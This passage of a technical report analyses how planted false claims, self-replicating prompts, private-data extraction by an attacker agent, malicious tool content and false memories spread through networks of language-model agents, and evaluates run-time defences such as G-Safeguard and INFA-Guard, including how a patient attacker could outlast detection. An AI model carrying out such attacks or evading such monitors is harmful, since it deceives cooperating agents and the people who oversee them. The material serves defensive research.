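| Agents reached in three steps, one exposure needed | 13 | Up to 53 |
| Two adjacent seeds, two exposures needed | Takes over the network | Usually stops at once |

Both networks have the same spectral radius and therefore the same invasion factor. A designer using only the invasion factor and the basic cooperation rule would consider them equivalent, but they behave in opposite ways under the two kinds of contagion.

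The clustered ring consists of overlapping triangles, which support cooperation when agents copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. A contagion that requires two exposures spreads through these same triangles. Clustering therefore speeds the spread of content that needs confirmation from several neighbours, but slows content that needs only one exposure.

Centola tested the prediction with people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). According to the Network Dynamics Group's *Spreading Behavior Online*, the project recruited more than 1,500 people to a health website and randomly assigned them to clustered or random networks. The health behaviour spread farther and faster in the clustered networks, and people were much more likely to adopt it when several neighbours already had.

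However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long links speed up even complex contagion if agents sometimes adopt after fewer exposures than they normally need. This is plausible on the ring. Suppose a long link exposes one agent in a distant region to the content once per round. If a single exposure works only 5% of the time, that agent still has about a 40% chance of adopting within ten rounds. Once a neighbour has also adopted, the content can start spreading through the new region in the usual way.

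In a team of six, clustering matters much less. If agents in the two partial meshes with nine links need two exposures to adopt content, its spread depends on which of the 15 possible pairs of agents starts with it. In the unclustered mesh, six pairs spread it to the whole team and nine spread it to nobody. In the clustered mesh, six pairs spread it to the whole team, six spread it to one more agent, and three spread it to nobody. On average, 3.6 agents end up with the content in the unclustered mesh and 4.0 in the clustered one. The difference is small because two agents can share a neighbour without being linked themselves, and clustering does not count these shared neighbours. Experiments on small teams are therefore unlikely to show much about the effect of clustering.

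### Which kind of contagion do language-model agents show?

Self-replicating prompts behave most like a simple contagion. In *AgentWorm*, one message from one agent was usually enough to pass the instruction on. An agent that treats text as a command does not need confirmation from other agents. Clustering should therefore slow such prompts down, while a few shortcuts or a channel that everyone reads would speed them up.

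False claims are harder to classify. The most direct evidence comes from Chataigner and colleagues' star network, where the central agent, running on Qwen3-8B, changed almost no final decisions unless the researchers corrupted all four outer agents. That result alone would fit a complex contagion with a high threshold, but a single corrupted message often changed the decisions of agents that read no other message, so three exposures could have less effect than one. The effect seems to depend on the share of an agent's sources that repeat the claim.

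This is only a partial test, because the centre had already given an answer and the agents that read one message had not. Some other models reacted more gradually. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation has no threshold, since each additional neighbour that repeats a claim moves the agent's belief by the same amount.

Density has a different effect if adoption depends on the share of neighbours who assert a claim. Suppose an agent adopts a claim once at least half of its neighbours assert it, and never drops it. In an ordinary ring, half means one of two neighbours, so a single seed spreads the claim to everyone. In the clustered ring, half means two of four, so it takes two adjacent seeds. If each agent is linked to the three nearest agents on each side, it takes three. Extra links protect the ring from a lone attacker but not from a large enough group of adjacent attackers. Yu and colleagues' complete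 network similarly did fairly well against one attacker and much worse against two.

Raising the threshold to a majority of neighbours stops the claim in all these rings, because an agent at the edge of a group of adopters has at most half of its neighbours inside the group. If agents resist whenever a single honest neighbour disagrees, as Qwen3-8B nearly did at the centre of the star, a claim can spread only to agents that have no honest neighbour. Clustering would then hardly matter, and the agents most at risk would be those that read just one other agent, such as the members of a pipeline.

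Real agents are unlikely to follow any of these thresholds exactly. Three of the models in *Corrupting Ties* gave different answers from run to run even without a planted message. With such randomness, some agents will adopt a claim after fewer exposures than usual, so a few long links could speed the spread of false claims even in a team whose agents normally wait for agreement.

Triangles can also lead an agent to count the same evidence twice, which the thresholds don't account for. Suppose agent A sends a false claim to B and C, and B then repeats it to C. C has now heard the claim from two agents, but B's message contains no new evidence. If C doesn't know where B got the claim, it may count it twice, particularly if B has reworded it and added its own reasons. Naming the original source in each message would let C notice the repetition.

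An experiment could settle much of this by running the same agents on a clustered ring and on a random network of equal degree, each with perhaps 30 or more agents. If planted claims spread faster in the random network, one exposure is probably enough for an agent to adopt a claim. If they spread only in the clustered ring, agents need confirmation first. The experiment should also vary the number of honest messages each agent reads. Otherwise, a threshold based on the number of messages repeating the claim could look the same as one based on their share of all messages read.

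### Does density speed both coordination and contagion?

Bisconti and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that dense connections speed up both coordination and contagion, while sparse connections limit spread but make it harder for a group to correct itself.

Earlier experiments partly support the claim about speed. Yazici and colleagues found that agents reached agreement sooner in denser networks. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Haiku agents lost accuracy faster in the complete network than in the ring, but their final accuracy was slightly lower in the ring, so faster contagion does not always reach more agents.

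Coordination also differs from cooperation. Agents coordinate when they settle on one plan or answer, and usually each of them gains by joining in. In the game that Ohtsuki and colleagues studied, an agent cooperates when it accepts a loss so that another agent benefits. Density can speed up coordination while undermining cooperation. Agents in a dense network might agree quickly on a schedule but stop sharing the work, because any agent that does nothing still receives help from many neighbours.

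The stag hunt lies between the two, since agents gain from cooperating only if their partners do the same. In Roca and colleagues' simulations, clustered lattices were especially good at promoting cooperation in this game, even where they made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Many joint tasks probably resemble a stag hunt. For example, two agents may both have to adopt a new file format before either benefits. In such tasks, clustering could help a team more than the degree rule suggests.

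Network reciprocity may not apply to language-model agents. The theory assumes that agents see how well their neighbours do and copy the successful ones. A language-model agent may instead help because of its training or its operator's instructions, and keep helping even if defectors do better. A team of agents working for one owner may not need network reciprocity, because the owner can tell every agent to help.

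None of the language-model experiments discussed so far measured both the spread of seeded content and agents' willingness to help at their own expense. Nakamura and colleagues came closest, recording agents' belief in false claims and the team's joint result in several topologies, but their meeting-scheduling task mostly required coordination. The proposed trade-off between cooperation and contagion therefore rests on combining two separate theories, and only the one about contagion has much evidence from language models.

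### Who works with whom, and who reads whom

So far, one network has determined both whom an agent helps and whom it copies. Software agents can have a separate network for each. Two agents may exchange services through a fixed form without reading each other's free text, and an agent may read posts from many others it never works with. Contagion through messages depends on who reads whom, while cooperation depends on both networks.

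Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, worked out the rule for this case. Let h be the number of partners each agent interacts with, g the number of agents it may copy, and l the number that are in both groups. In large random networks with death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > hg/l

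If the two networks are identical, h, g and l are equal and the rule reduces to the familiar b/c > k. If they have no links in common, l is zero and no ratio is high enough. An agent then helps only agents that never copy it or compete with it locally, so cooperators gain nothing from having other cooperators nearby. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, the results matched the rule more closely in the larger networks. One combination tested was five partners, three agents to copy and an overlap of two, for which the rule requires a ratio above 7.5.

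The formula suggests that having agents read fewer of their partners could reduce contagion without making cooperation harder. If agents interact with six partners and read all six, the required ratio is 6 × 6/6 = 6. If each agent reads only three of its six partners, the ratio is still 6 × 3/3 = 6. But the reading network has half as many links, so the invasion factor is also halved if exposure per link is fixed. The required ratio depends only on the number of partners, as long as agents read only their partners.

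Adding outside sources has the opposite effect. If agents interact with three partners and read only those three, the required ratio is 3. If they also read three agents they do not interact with, the ratio rises to 3 × 6/3 = 6, and the invasion factor doubles. A public feed is an extreme case, because it lets an agent read thousands of others it does not interact with.

A designer could also make some links stronger than others. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2017) found that cooperation does best in societies based on strong ties between pairs. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaced the number of neighbours with an "effective degree", which adjusts that number for differences in link strength.

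Taylor and colleagues' formula allows a rough calculation for a large symmetric network. Suppose each agent has four neighbours and gives 70% of its interactions and attention to one of them and 10% to each of the others. The average weight of the link it uses is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so it has 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9 effective neighbours. Cooperation then requires a ratio of about 1.9 instead of 4. Concentrating influence in this way leaves the invasion factor unchanged if the total influence each agent sends is fixed.

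Both changes reduce the number of agents whose views regularly reach any one agent, so honest peers may also do less to dilute false claims. An agent that gives most of its attention to one partner has little protection if that partner is wrong. If agents help because they are instructed to, changing who reads whom will alter the spread of false claims without affecting cooperation.

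## What is lost when a network is made sparse or split into modules?

An agent that reads messages from fewer other agents is less likely to receive a false claim, but also less likely to receive a correction. It may have fewer opinions to compare, wait longer for the corrections it does get, depend on a few agents for information from the rest of the network, and mistake agreement within its own small group for good evidence. These losses can be quantified even in a team of ten agents.

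### Ten agents, whole and divided

Suppose exposure per link is fixed and each link produces 0.2 adoptions on average. In a complete network where every agent has nine neighbours, the spectral radius is 9 and the invasion factor is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, so a false claim will tend to multiply.

Now divide the agents into two modules of five, each a complete network, with a single link between them. This link is a bridge, and the agents at its ends are bridge agents. Let each bridge agent score b and each of the other eight agents score a. An ordinary agent has three ordinary neighbours and one bridge agent, while a bridge agent has four ordinary neighbours and the other bridge agent. Then

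λa = 3a + b and λb = 4a + b

which gives λ = 2 + √5 = 4.24. The invasion factor is 0.85, so the claim will tend to die out.

Agents become less accurate because each one sees fewer signals. Suppose each agent follows the majority of its own and its neighbours' independent signals, each of which is right 70% of the time, as in the benchmark from *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. An agent that sees ten signals in the complete network is right 90% of the time, compared with 84% for an agent that sees five in a module. The bridge agents, which connect modules, see a sixth signal but do no better because they break ties with a coin toss.

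| Ten agents arranged as | Links | Spectral radius | Invasion factor | Accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 45 | 9.00 | 1.80 | 90% |
| Two modules, two outside links per agent | 30 | 6.00 | 1.20 | 87% |
| Two modules, two separate bridges | 22 | 4.45 | 0.89 | 84% |
| Two modules, one bridge | 21 | 4.24 | 0.85 | 84% |
| Two modules, no bridge | 20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 84% |

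These figures reflect the number of links more than the division into modules. Each agent in a clustered ring of ten also has four neighbours, and the ring has the same invasion factor and accuracy as two unconnected modules.

Modules add a barrier to the spread of claims. Suppose each agent that adopts a claim gets one attempt to persuade each neighbour, with a 20% chance of success. On average, a claim that starts at a random agent reaches 64% of the others in the complete network, but only 16% in the network with one bridge. The barrier is much less effective against persuasive claims. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the claim reaches 72% of the others in the network with one bridge.

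When each sender has a fixed budget, the invasion factor does not depend on the links, so it stays at 1.8 when the team is divided. The bridge may still confine the outbreak to one module, because a bridge agent directs only a fifth of its budget to the other. But if a sender's whole budget produces fewer than one adoption, the claim tends to die out whether or not the team is divided. Dividing the team then brings little benefit, and it still lowers accuracy by six points, to 84%, if agents read one signal from each neighbour.

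### Fewer opinions to compare

The loss of six points assumes independent signals. It should be smaller when agents share a model and therefore many errors.

Experiments on honest debate are consistent with a small loss. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested teams of six GPT-3.5 agents that answered alone, read one another's solutions and then voted. On 100 algebra problems, accuracy was 64.0% in the complete network and 66.0% in a ring. On 100 school mathematics problems, it was 84.5% in both. The ring used over 40% fewer input tokens. Accuracy in two networks of intermediate density differed slightly from these figures, with no clear trend.

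To explain why having fewer peers did so little harm, the researchers showed a single agent different numbers of right and wrong solutions to three problems. Seeing more solutions helped the agent when most were right, but made it much more likely to go wrong when most were wrong. The test covered only three problems, but the majority rule predicts the same reversal. If signals in the ten-agent team are right only 40% of the time, an agent is right 27% of the time in the complete network and 32% in a module. Sparse links therefore reduce accuracy on questions that most agents get right and can improve it on questions that most get wrong.

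In a later study, *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared sparse networks in debates among eight GPT-4o-mini agents, each of which read two others per round. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 76.3% in a fixed ring, 76.9% when agents read two new random peers each round, and 76.3% when a learned method chose the links. Tests with three other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, also found no consistent advantage for the ring or for random peers. The study did not include a complete network, so it does not show what is lost when a network is made sparse.

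The two sparse designs differ more in how well they contain errors than in accuracy. As with random pairing, choosing new peers each round can let a false claim spread through a large team much faster than a fixed ring would. Teams with random peers scored 77.3% after three rounds and 76.9% after fourteen, and the shorter debate used about a fifth of the tokens. Three rounds include only two exchanges of messages, so a false claim in a fixed ring of eight could reach at most four of the seven other agents. Wang and colleagues tested the short debate only with random peers, but their results suggest that ending a discussion early may contain errors with little loss of accuracy.

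### No links does not mean no errors

In the sparsest possible network, agents work entirely alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested such teams on tasks including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. Their 260 configurations used models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In "independent" teams, agents did not communicate, and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In "centralised" teams, which form a star, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work.

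The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, "decentralised" teams (which are complete networks) by 7.8, and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that always failed would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

| System | Reported error amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
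|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Complete network | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |

The last column, which is derived from the paper's overall success rates, is the more useful comparison. Independent teams failed 18% more often, not seventeen times as often. Kim and colleagues also distinguish the two measures, and put the task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. They estimated the larger figures from the tokens in each run's records, to measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. This is puzzling because independent teams had the highest figure, yet they recorded no coordination failures in those teams.

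*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes both figures beside a theorem that a team of n agents handling independent subtasks is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent. The teams in the main analysis of Kim and colleagues had at most four agents, so 17.2 would exceed this limit if it were a ratio of failure probabilities.

Independent teams probably did badly because nothing removed their errors. Suppose each of five agents handles a different part of a job and is right 70% of the time. If the aggregator joins the parts, the whole job is right 17% of the time. If all five instead answer the same question and vote, they are right 84% of the time. Neither team has any links between its agents, so the difference comes entirely from the division of work and the aggregation rule.

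The error types also suggest that checking helped. Independent teams left out necessary context in 24.1% of cases and centralised teams in 8.3%. For logical contradictions, the rates were 16.8% and 9.1%. This advantage depends on a reliable orchestrator, and the study did not test an attacker at the centre of the star. Checking did not always make up for the performance lost to coordination. On a planning task set in Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%.

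### Slower corrections and slower mistakes

In the complete ten-agent network, a warning can reach everyone in one round. When a single bridge joins two modules, a warning from an ordinary agent takes three rounds to reach the ordinary agents in the other module. A false claim takes just as long to cross, so the delay does the most harm when the claim starts spreading before the warning.

In some tasks, agents need links to eliminate errors. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) studies agents that test competing hypotheses and share their results. It estimates a critical communication degree, the number of links per agent at which wrong hypotheses begin to die out instead of multiplying. In this setting, more links reduce the spread of errors because one agent's failed test can keep others from pursuing the same wrong hypothesis.

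The agents often left out results, especially negative ones that could have ruled out a hypothesis. This raised the number of links they needed, though adding links will not do much for corrections that agents never send. More reasoning by GPT-6-luna usually raised the number too, because the agents pursued the same promising paths and explored fewer alternatives.

Slower communication can also make a group more reliable. Kevin Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) by simulating scientists who choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, then updates its beliefs from its own results and its neighbours'. In a complete network, a run of bad luck with the better method can persuade everyone to abandon it, after which nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the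 mistake. In a ring, the unlucky results reach only two neighbours, and scientists elsewhere keep testing the method. Scientists in rings therefore settled on the better method more often than those in complete networks, but took longer.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial beliefs can also keep a group from abandoning a good option too soon. But combining strong beliefs with sparse communication can leave the group divided indefinitely. A designer who makes agents stubborn to protect them from false claims may therefore have less reason to make the network sparse as well.

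Sparse networks have an advantage only under some conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that fewer links helped only when learning was difficult, for example when the two methods were nearly equally effective and each scientist collected little evidence at a time.

An experiment with language models suggests that the distance between agents in a network affects their performance only when they start with different ideas. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had sixteen agents running on gpt-oss-120b search a hidden landscape for its highest point. Each agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The eight networks had the same number of links, but the average distance between agents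 ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links. Shorter distances significantly raised total payoffs when the researchers told agents to pick their first location at random. Without this instruction, agents tended to start at the centre of the grid, and distance had no significant effect. The one-sentence instruction raised payoffs by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight networks.

This result does not refute Zollman's, because total payoff over fifteen rounds rewards a group for finding a good location quickly, while Zollman measured whether a group eventually settled on the better option. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites earlier language-model studies to support the view that less efficient networks preserve the diversity needed for exploration. The findings of He and colleagues suggest that a sparse network can preserve diversity only if the agents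 have some to begin with. Copies of one model with the same prompt may have very little.

### Dependence on bridge agents

In the ten-agent network with one bridge, 25 of the 45 pairs of agents are in different modules, and all messages between the modules must cross the bridge. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) identifies bridge agents by the share of shortest paths that pass through them, and notes that these agents matter for both useful coordination and dangerous contagion.

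Suppose each bridge agent passes on a warning 90% of the time. A warning from an ordinary agent then reaches the other module 81% of the time. Adding a second bridge between a different pair of agents raises this to 96% if the two routes fail independently, and raises the invasion factor only from 0.85 to 0.89. By these measures, the second bridge is worth adding, although false claims can also cross it.

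Salathé and Jones simulated epidemics in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure* (2010) and found that, in strongly modular networks, vaccinating people who connected communities worked better than vaccinating those with the most contacts. The equivalent for agents would be to check messages between modules first. The check should not rely on the same model as the agents because, as Bisconti and colleagues warn, supervising models can share the biases of the agents they monitor.

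Li and colleagues provide limited evidence for placing stronger models at important positions. They put one GPT-3.5 agent in a team with five weaker Mistral 7B agents and had them judge which of two responses was less harmful. Accuracy was 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre of the network and 65.8% with it at the edge. The difference was small, and the central position was a hub rather than a bridge.

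In *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure in animal social networks* (2017), Sah and colleagues studied how disease spreads through simulated networks and the social networks of 43 animal species. Modular structure had little effect until networks were very strongly divided. Beyond that point, outbreaks were smaller but lasted longer, because the disease became trapped in a few groups and moved slowly between them. A few modules with many links between them may therefore give a team of agents little protection.

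The usual measure of division is modularity, the share of links inside modules minus the share expected if links were random. In the ten-agent team with one bridge, 20 of 21 links are inside modules and the expected share is half, so modularity is 0.45. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the agent platform Moltbook, found a modularity of 0.90 among 804 agents in 99 communities, but only when it excluded the site's general forum. Like the shared files discussed earlier, a forum that everyone can read may connect groups that otherwise look separate.

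### False agreement inside a module

After the ten agents exchange signals, the four ordinary agents in a module always agree because they have all read the same five signals, and they are wrong 16% of the time. In the complete network, all ten agents agree whenever the evidence is not tied, and in those cases they are wrong only 5% of the time. An agent should therefore trust agreement among the other agents much less in a module.

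Comparing the modules recovers much of the lost information. When the ordinary agents in both modules reach the same answer, it is wrong less than 4% of the time. The modules disagree on 27% of questions, which shows that one of them has made a mistake. This comparison works only if something outside the modules makes it before the modules influence each other. Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct answer if the modules share a model or a source.

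If a false claim spreads as a complex contagion, modules can also help it become established. *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh et al., 2014) uses a model in which adoption depends on the share of an agent's neighbours that have already adopted. In this model, information needed the fewest initial adopters to spread through the whole network when modularity was at an intermediate level.

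For example, suppose each agent in the ten-agent team adopts a claim when at least a quarter of its neighbours assert it, and the claim starts with two agents in the same module.

- In the complete network, each other agent hears it from two of nine neighbours, or 22%, and the claim stops.
- With one bridge, the claim takes over the first module. The bridge agent in the other module then hears it from one of five neighbours, or 20%, and the claim stops there.
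- If every agent has two links to the other module, the first module adopts the claim, and each agent in the second then hears it from two of six neighbours, or 33%. The whole team adopts it.

The complete network dilutes the claim before it can take hold, and the single bridge keeps it from spreading further once it has. The network in between does neither, so adding links to a strongly divided team could increase this kind of contagion before further links reduce it.

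*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested a design very similar to the ten-agent example. Ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, played repeated games in which they could see some of the others' past actions but could not exchange messages. The study compared four networks, each with 40 one-way observation links: one with hubs, one in which all agents had the same number of links, one that mixed the group well, and one with two communities and a bridge. The two-community network had a modularity of 0.45, like the example.

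The choice of network made almost no difference when an agent's own interest broadly matched the group's, as in coordination games. When the two conflicted, the modular network gave the worst results. In a public-goods game, for instance, each agent gains by letting others contribute, and the researchers report that modules allowed this harmful behaviour to become entrenched. This goes against the hope that small neighbourhoods protect cooperation.

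In a separate comparison, letting agents see more helped or made no difference in games where their interests matched, but tended to reduce the group's payoff where their interests conflicted. In the public-goods game, the group did best when agents could not see any individual's past actions. The results come from one small model, and modularity varied together with clustering and other features of the four networks, so the results do not show that modularity alone caused the harm.

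### Does sparsity also protect private data?

Much of the case for and against modules comes from other fields. Experiments with language models have measured how accuracy changes when agents have fewer peers and how dividing a network affects behaviour in games. The advice on protecting bridge agents, the threshold below which modules fail to contain outbreaks, and the warning about intermediate modularity come from models of how disease and information spread. Zollman's trade-off between speed and reliability comes from simulations of scientists.

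*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how distance affects the leakage of private data among language-model agents. One agent received a document containing invented personal details. Another agent, the attacker, tried to obtain them over ten rounds by presenting its questions as necessary for a shared task. Leakage was defined as the share of 104 private details that appeared in the attacker's final message or that a judging model could infer from it.

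With six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, leakage averaged 25.3% in the complete network, 17.0% in the ring and 13.0% in the chain. The next table breaks down the results by distance between the attacker and the agent with the document.

| Links between attacker and document holder | Complete network | Ring | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | – | 15.4% | 11.9% |
| 3 | – | 6.1% | 4.9% |
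| 4 | – | – | 2.9% |
| 5 | – | – | 1.3% |

Leakage between direct neighbours was about the same in the chain as in the complete network, so having fewer neighbours did not make an agent leak less to each one. The chain's average was lower because each additional link between agents cut leakage by roughly half.

If the chain's rates applied to the ten-agent team with one bridge, leakage between a random pair would be about 16%, compared with 25% in the complete network. Almost all of the reduction would come from pairs in different modules. An attacker in the same module as the document holder would still obtain about a quarter of the details.

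Topology mattered less for models that leaked less. DeepSeek-V3.1 also leaked more in the complete network (18.7%) than in the chain (11.5%). GPT-4o leaked 4.5% in the complete network and 2.2% in the chain, but its results varied considerably between runs. GPT-4o-mini leaked about equally in the two (4.3% and 4.1%) and most in the tree (5.3%). With Llama-3.1-70B, dates and places leaked most easily, while regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked at all.

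The case for sparsity is simpler for private data than for false claims, because honest neighbours can correct an agent's false belief but cannot undo a leak. A team could keep the links that agents use to compare answers but limit what they send, for example to a choice of answer and a confidence score. This would make leaks of private details less likely, but agents would no longer see the reasoning that helps them recognise one another's mistakes.

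## Can spread be stopped by cutting links during a run?

A designer could avoid some of the drawbacks of a sparse network by giving a team many links and removing some only when an agent seems to have gone wrong. The defences in this section respond to the conversation as it happens, unlike methods such as EIB-Learner, which choose the links before the agents start talking.

Defences that act during a run follow roughly the same procedure. Software records who said what to whom and scores each agent or message for signs of corruption. It can then cut a suspect agent's links, hold back a message, repair or replace the agent, or lower the weight its neighbours give it.

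### How G-Safeguard isolates an agent

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts links between agents. The system builds a graph of the conversation in which each node holds an agent's answers and each link holds the messages sent along it. It takes four steps after every round.

1. A text encoder turns the answers and messages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
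2. A graph neural network, as in EIB-Learner, adds information from each agent's neighbours and their messages.
3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is an attacker.
4. The system removes the outgoing links of flagged agents for the next round. These agents can still receive messages, but nobody hears from them.

The researchers trained the detector on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, with labels showing which agents were attackers. The training networks had densities from 0.2 to 1. They tested the detector with five models on chains, trees, stars and random networks. In the attack they call prompt injection, some agents are instructed to argue for a wrong answer, which is closer to what this report calls planted misinformation.

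The next table shows the percentage of agents that were wrong on commonsense questions under this attack, averaged over the five models.

| Topology | Before any messages | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26 | 48 | 29 |
| Tree | 27 | 48 | 31 |
| Star | 28 | 55 | 30 |
| Random network | 25 | 54 | 29 |

Without a defence, errors spread further in the star and random networks than in the other two. With G-Safeguard, all four topologies ended within about two points of one another, so the defence removed most of the spread and most of the difference between topologies.

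Wang and colleagues report recovering over 40% of performance under prompt injection. If this means a drop of 40 percentage points in the share of wrong agents, only three of their 60 comparisons reach it, all with DeepSeek-V3 in a star or random network. The average drop was about 21 points on commonsense questions and 22 on MMLU. On school mathematics, errors hardly spread even without a defence, so there was little to recover.

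The only baseline was a team with no defence, and the main results table doesn't list team size. In a separate test, a detector trained on teams of eight also worked on teams of 20 to 80. In the 80-agent team, 2% of agents were wrong after three rounds, compared with 23% without the defence.

Zhou and colleagues, a rival team, have since reproduced part of the result. They ran G-Safeguard on GPT-4o-mini agents in random networks, where it cut the share of agents that answered commonsense questions wrongly from 59.3% to 31.7%. The original figures for the same model and type of network were 54.2% and 29.4%. The rival team had no reason to exaggerate how well the method works, so this is fairly good evidence that it works against attackers who openly argue for wrong answers.

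### How much time does a detector have?

The table shows how many agents in a group of six, one of which is the seed, have not yet been exposed when the detector acts. It assumes that every exposure leads to adoption and that a message crosses one link per round.

| Topology and position of the seed | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
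| Star, hub | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Star, edge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two triangles with one bridge, away from the bridge | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain, end | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A detector that needs two rounds is too late in the complete network, and in the ring only one agent is still untouched by then. If the seed is agent 1, the untouched agent is agent 4, which reads only agents 3 and 5. Both are honest agents that adopted the claim in the second round, so cutting the seed's links does not protect agent 4. The detector must also flag agents 3 and 5 so that the defence can silence or correct them.

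Real agents do not adopt everything they read, which gives a detector more time in dense networks. In the star network with DeepSeek-V3 and no defence, the share of agents answering commonsense questions incorrectly rose from 25% to 48% after one round, 66% after two and 74% after three. A detector that acted after the first round could still have prevented about half of the increase.

In this experiment, the chain gave a detector no more time than the star did, since just over 80% of the total increase had occurred by the second round in both. The order in which agents speak may explain this. In the setup that Wang and colleagues describe, each agent answers only after the agents upstream of it have answered, so a claim can travel the whole chain in one round. A sparse network gives a detector extra time only if the system can check and intervene between messages within a round.

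G-Safeguard seems to have caught many attackers from their opening answers. After the first exchange in the same star, 29% of agents were wrong with the defence and 48% without it. G-Safeguard could do this because the attackers argued for wrong answers from the start. An attacker that behaved well for a round would gain time to spread its claim. Yang and colleagues report that another defence, SAIGuard, avoids the delay by predicting how a message would change the receiving agent and blocking harmful messages before delivery.

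### Repairing agents instead of isolating them

Zhou and colleagues' defence, INFA-Guard, gives each agent two scores, one for being an original attacker and one for being infected. It uses changes in answers between rounds to detect infected agents.

It also uses the network to judge which agents are infected. An honest agent should be able to catch an error only from a neighbour, so if the detector flags an agent but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the system either clears the agent or suspects a neighbour. This assumes that the diagram includes every channel. If an agent picked up the claim from a shared file, the system could wrongly clear that agent or accuse an innocent neighbour.

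INFA-Guard then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker and uses a language model to remove malicious content from infected agents' replies, leaving every link in place. The table shows the percentage of wrong or compromised agents after three rounds in random networks with no defence, with G-Safeguard, and with INFA-Guard.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
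|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, commonsense | 59.3 / 31.7 / 23.3 | 79.3 / 26.3 / 13.4 |
| Wrong answers, MMLU | 41.0 / 17.5 / 15.0 | 58.3 / 22.7 / 20.0 |
| Wrong answers, mathematics | 18.0 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 11.0 / 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Malicious tool content | 67.5 / 13.1 / 2.1 | 14.3 / 7.3 / 3.7 |
| False memories | 38.3 / 18.0 / 6.1 | 44.0 / 13.3 / 8.7 |

INFA-Guard did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every test. AgentSafe, another defence Zhou and colleagues ran, did better than INFA-Guard against malicious tool content with Qwen3-235B, with a rate of 0.3%, although they claim INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every test.

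Some of the differences are small. Most of the majority-vote accuracies in this comparison correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 60, so each test probably had 60 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini on commonsense questions, the majority vote was right 76.7% of the time with INFA-Guard and 68.3% with G-Safeguard, a difference of five tasks. The share of wrong agents may also favour replacement. If it includes the attackers, replacing them with honest copies lowers it even when no other agent benefits.

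Copying an agent also copies its mistakes, so one view counts twice in a vote. The replacement takes on the copied agent's role, memory and tools too, so a software team could lose its only programmer and gain a second tester. If the agent that looks most trustworthy is a hidden attacker, the defence creates a second attacker.

### Checking claims and leaving the links alone

*From Spark to Fire* treats the topology as fixed because changing links during a run could disrupt the division of work. Before designing a defence, the researchers measured how one error spreads in six software frameworks, two for each topology. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions.

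In the chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached the workers once the hub had adopted it. In the complete networks, which the paper calls meshes, it reached nearly every agent within the first three message steps. Five of the six frameworks ended with every agent infected, so topology affected how fast the error spread more than how far it finally reached.

In star networks, an error planted at the hub infected every agent in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while one planted at a worker infected only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

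The defence sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. The defence has three modes for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from hubs and other influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The defence also records where each claim came from and which claims depend on it, so an auditor can trace an error to its source.

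The defence checks messages before delivery, so it doesn't have to wait for a suspicious pattern to develop over several rounds, but each message takes longer. The strict mode took about twice as long as asking agents to review their own output and used more than four times as many tokens.

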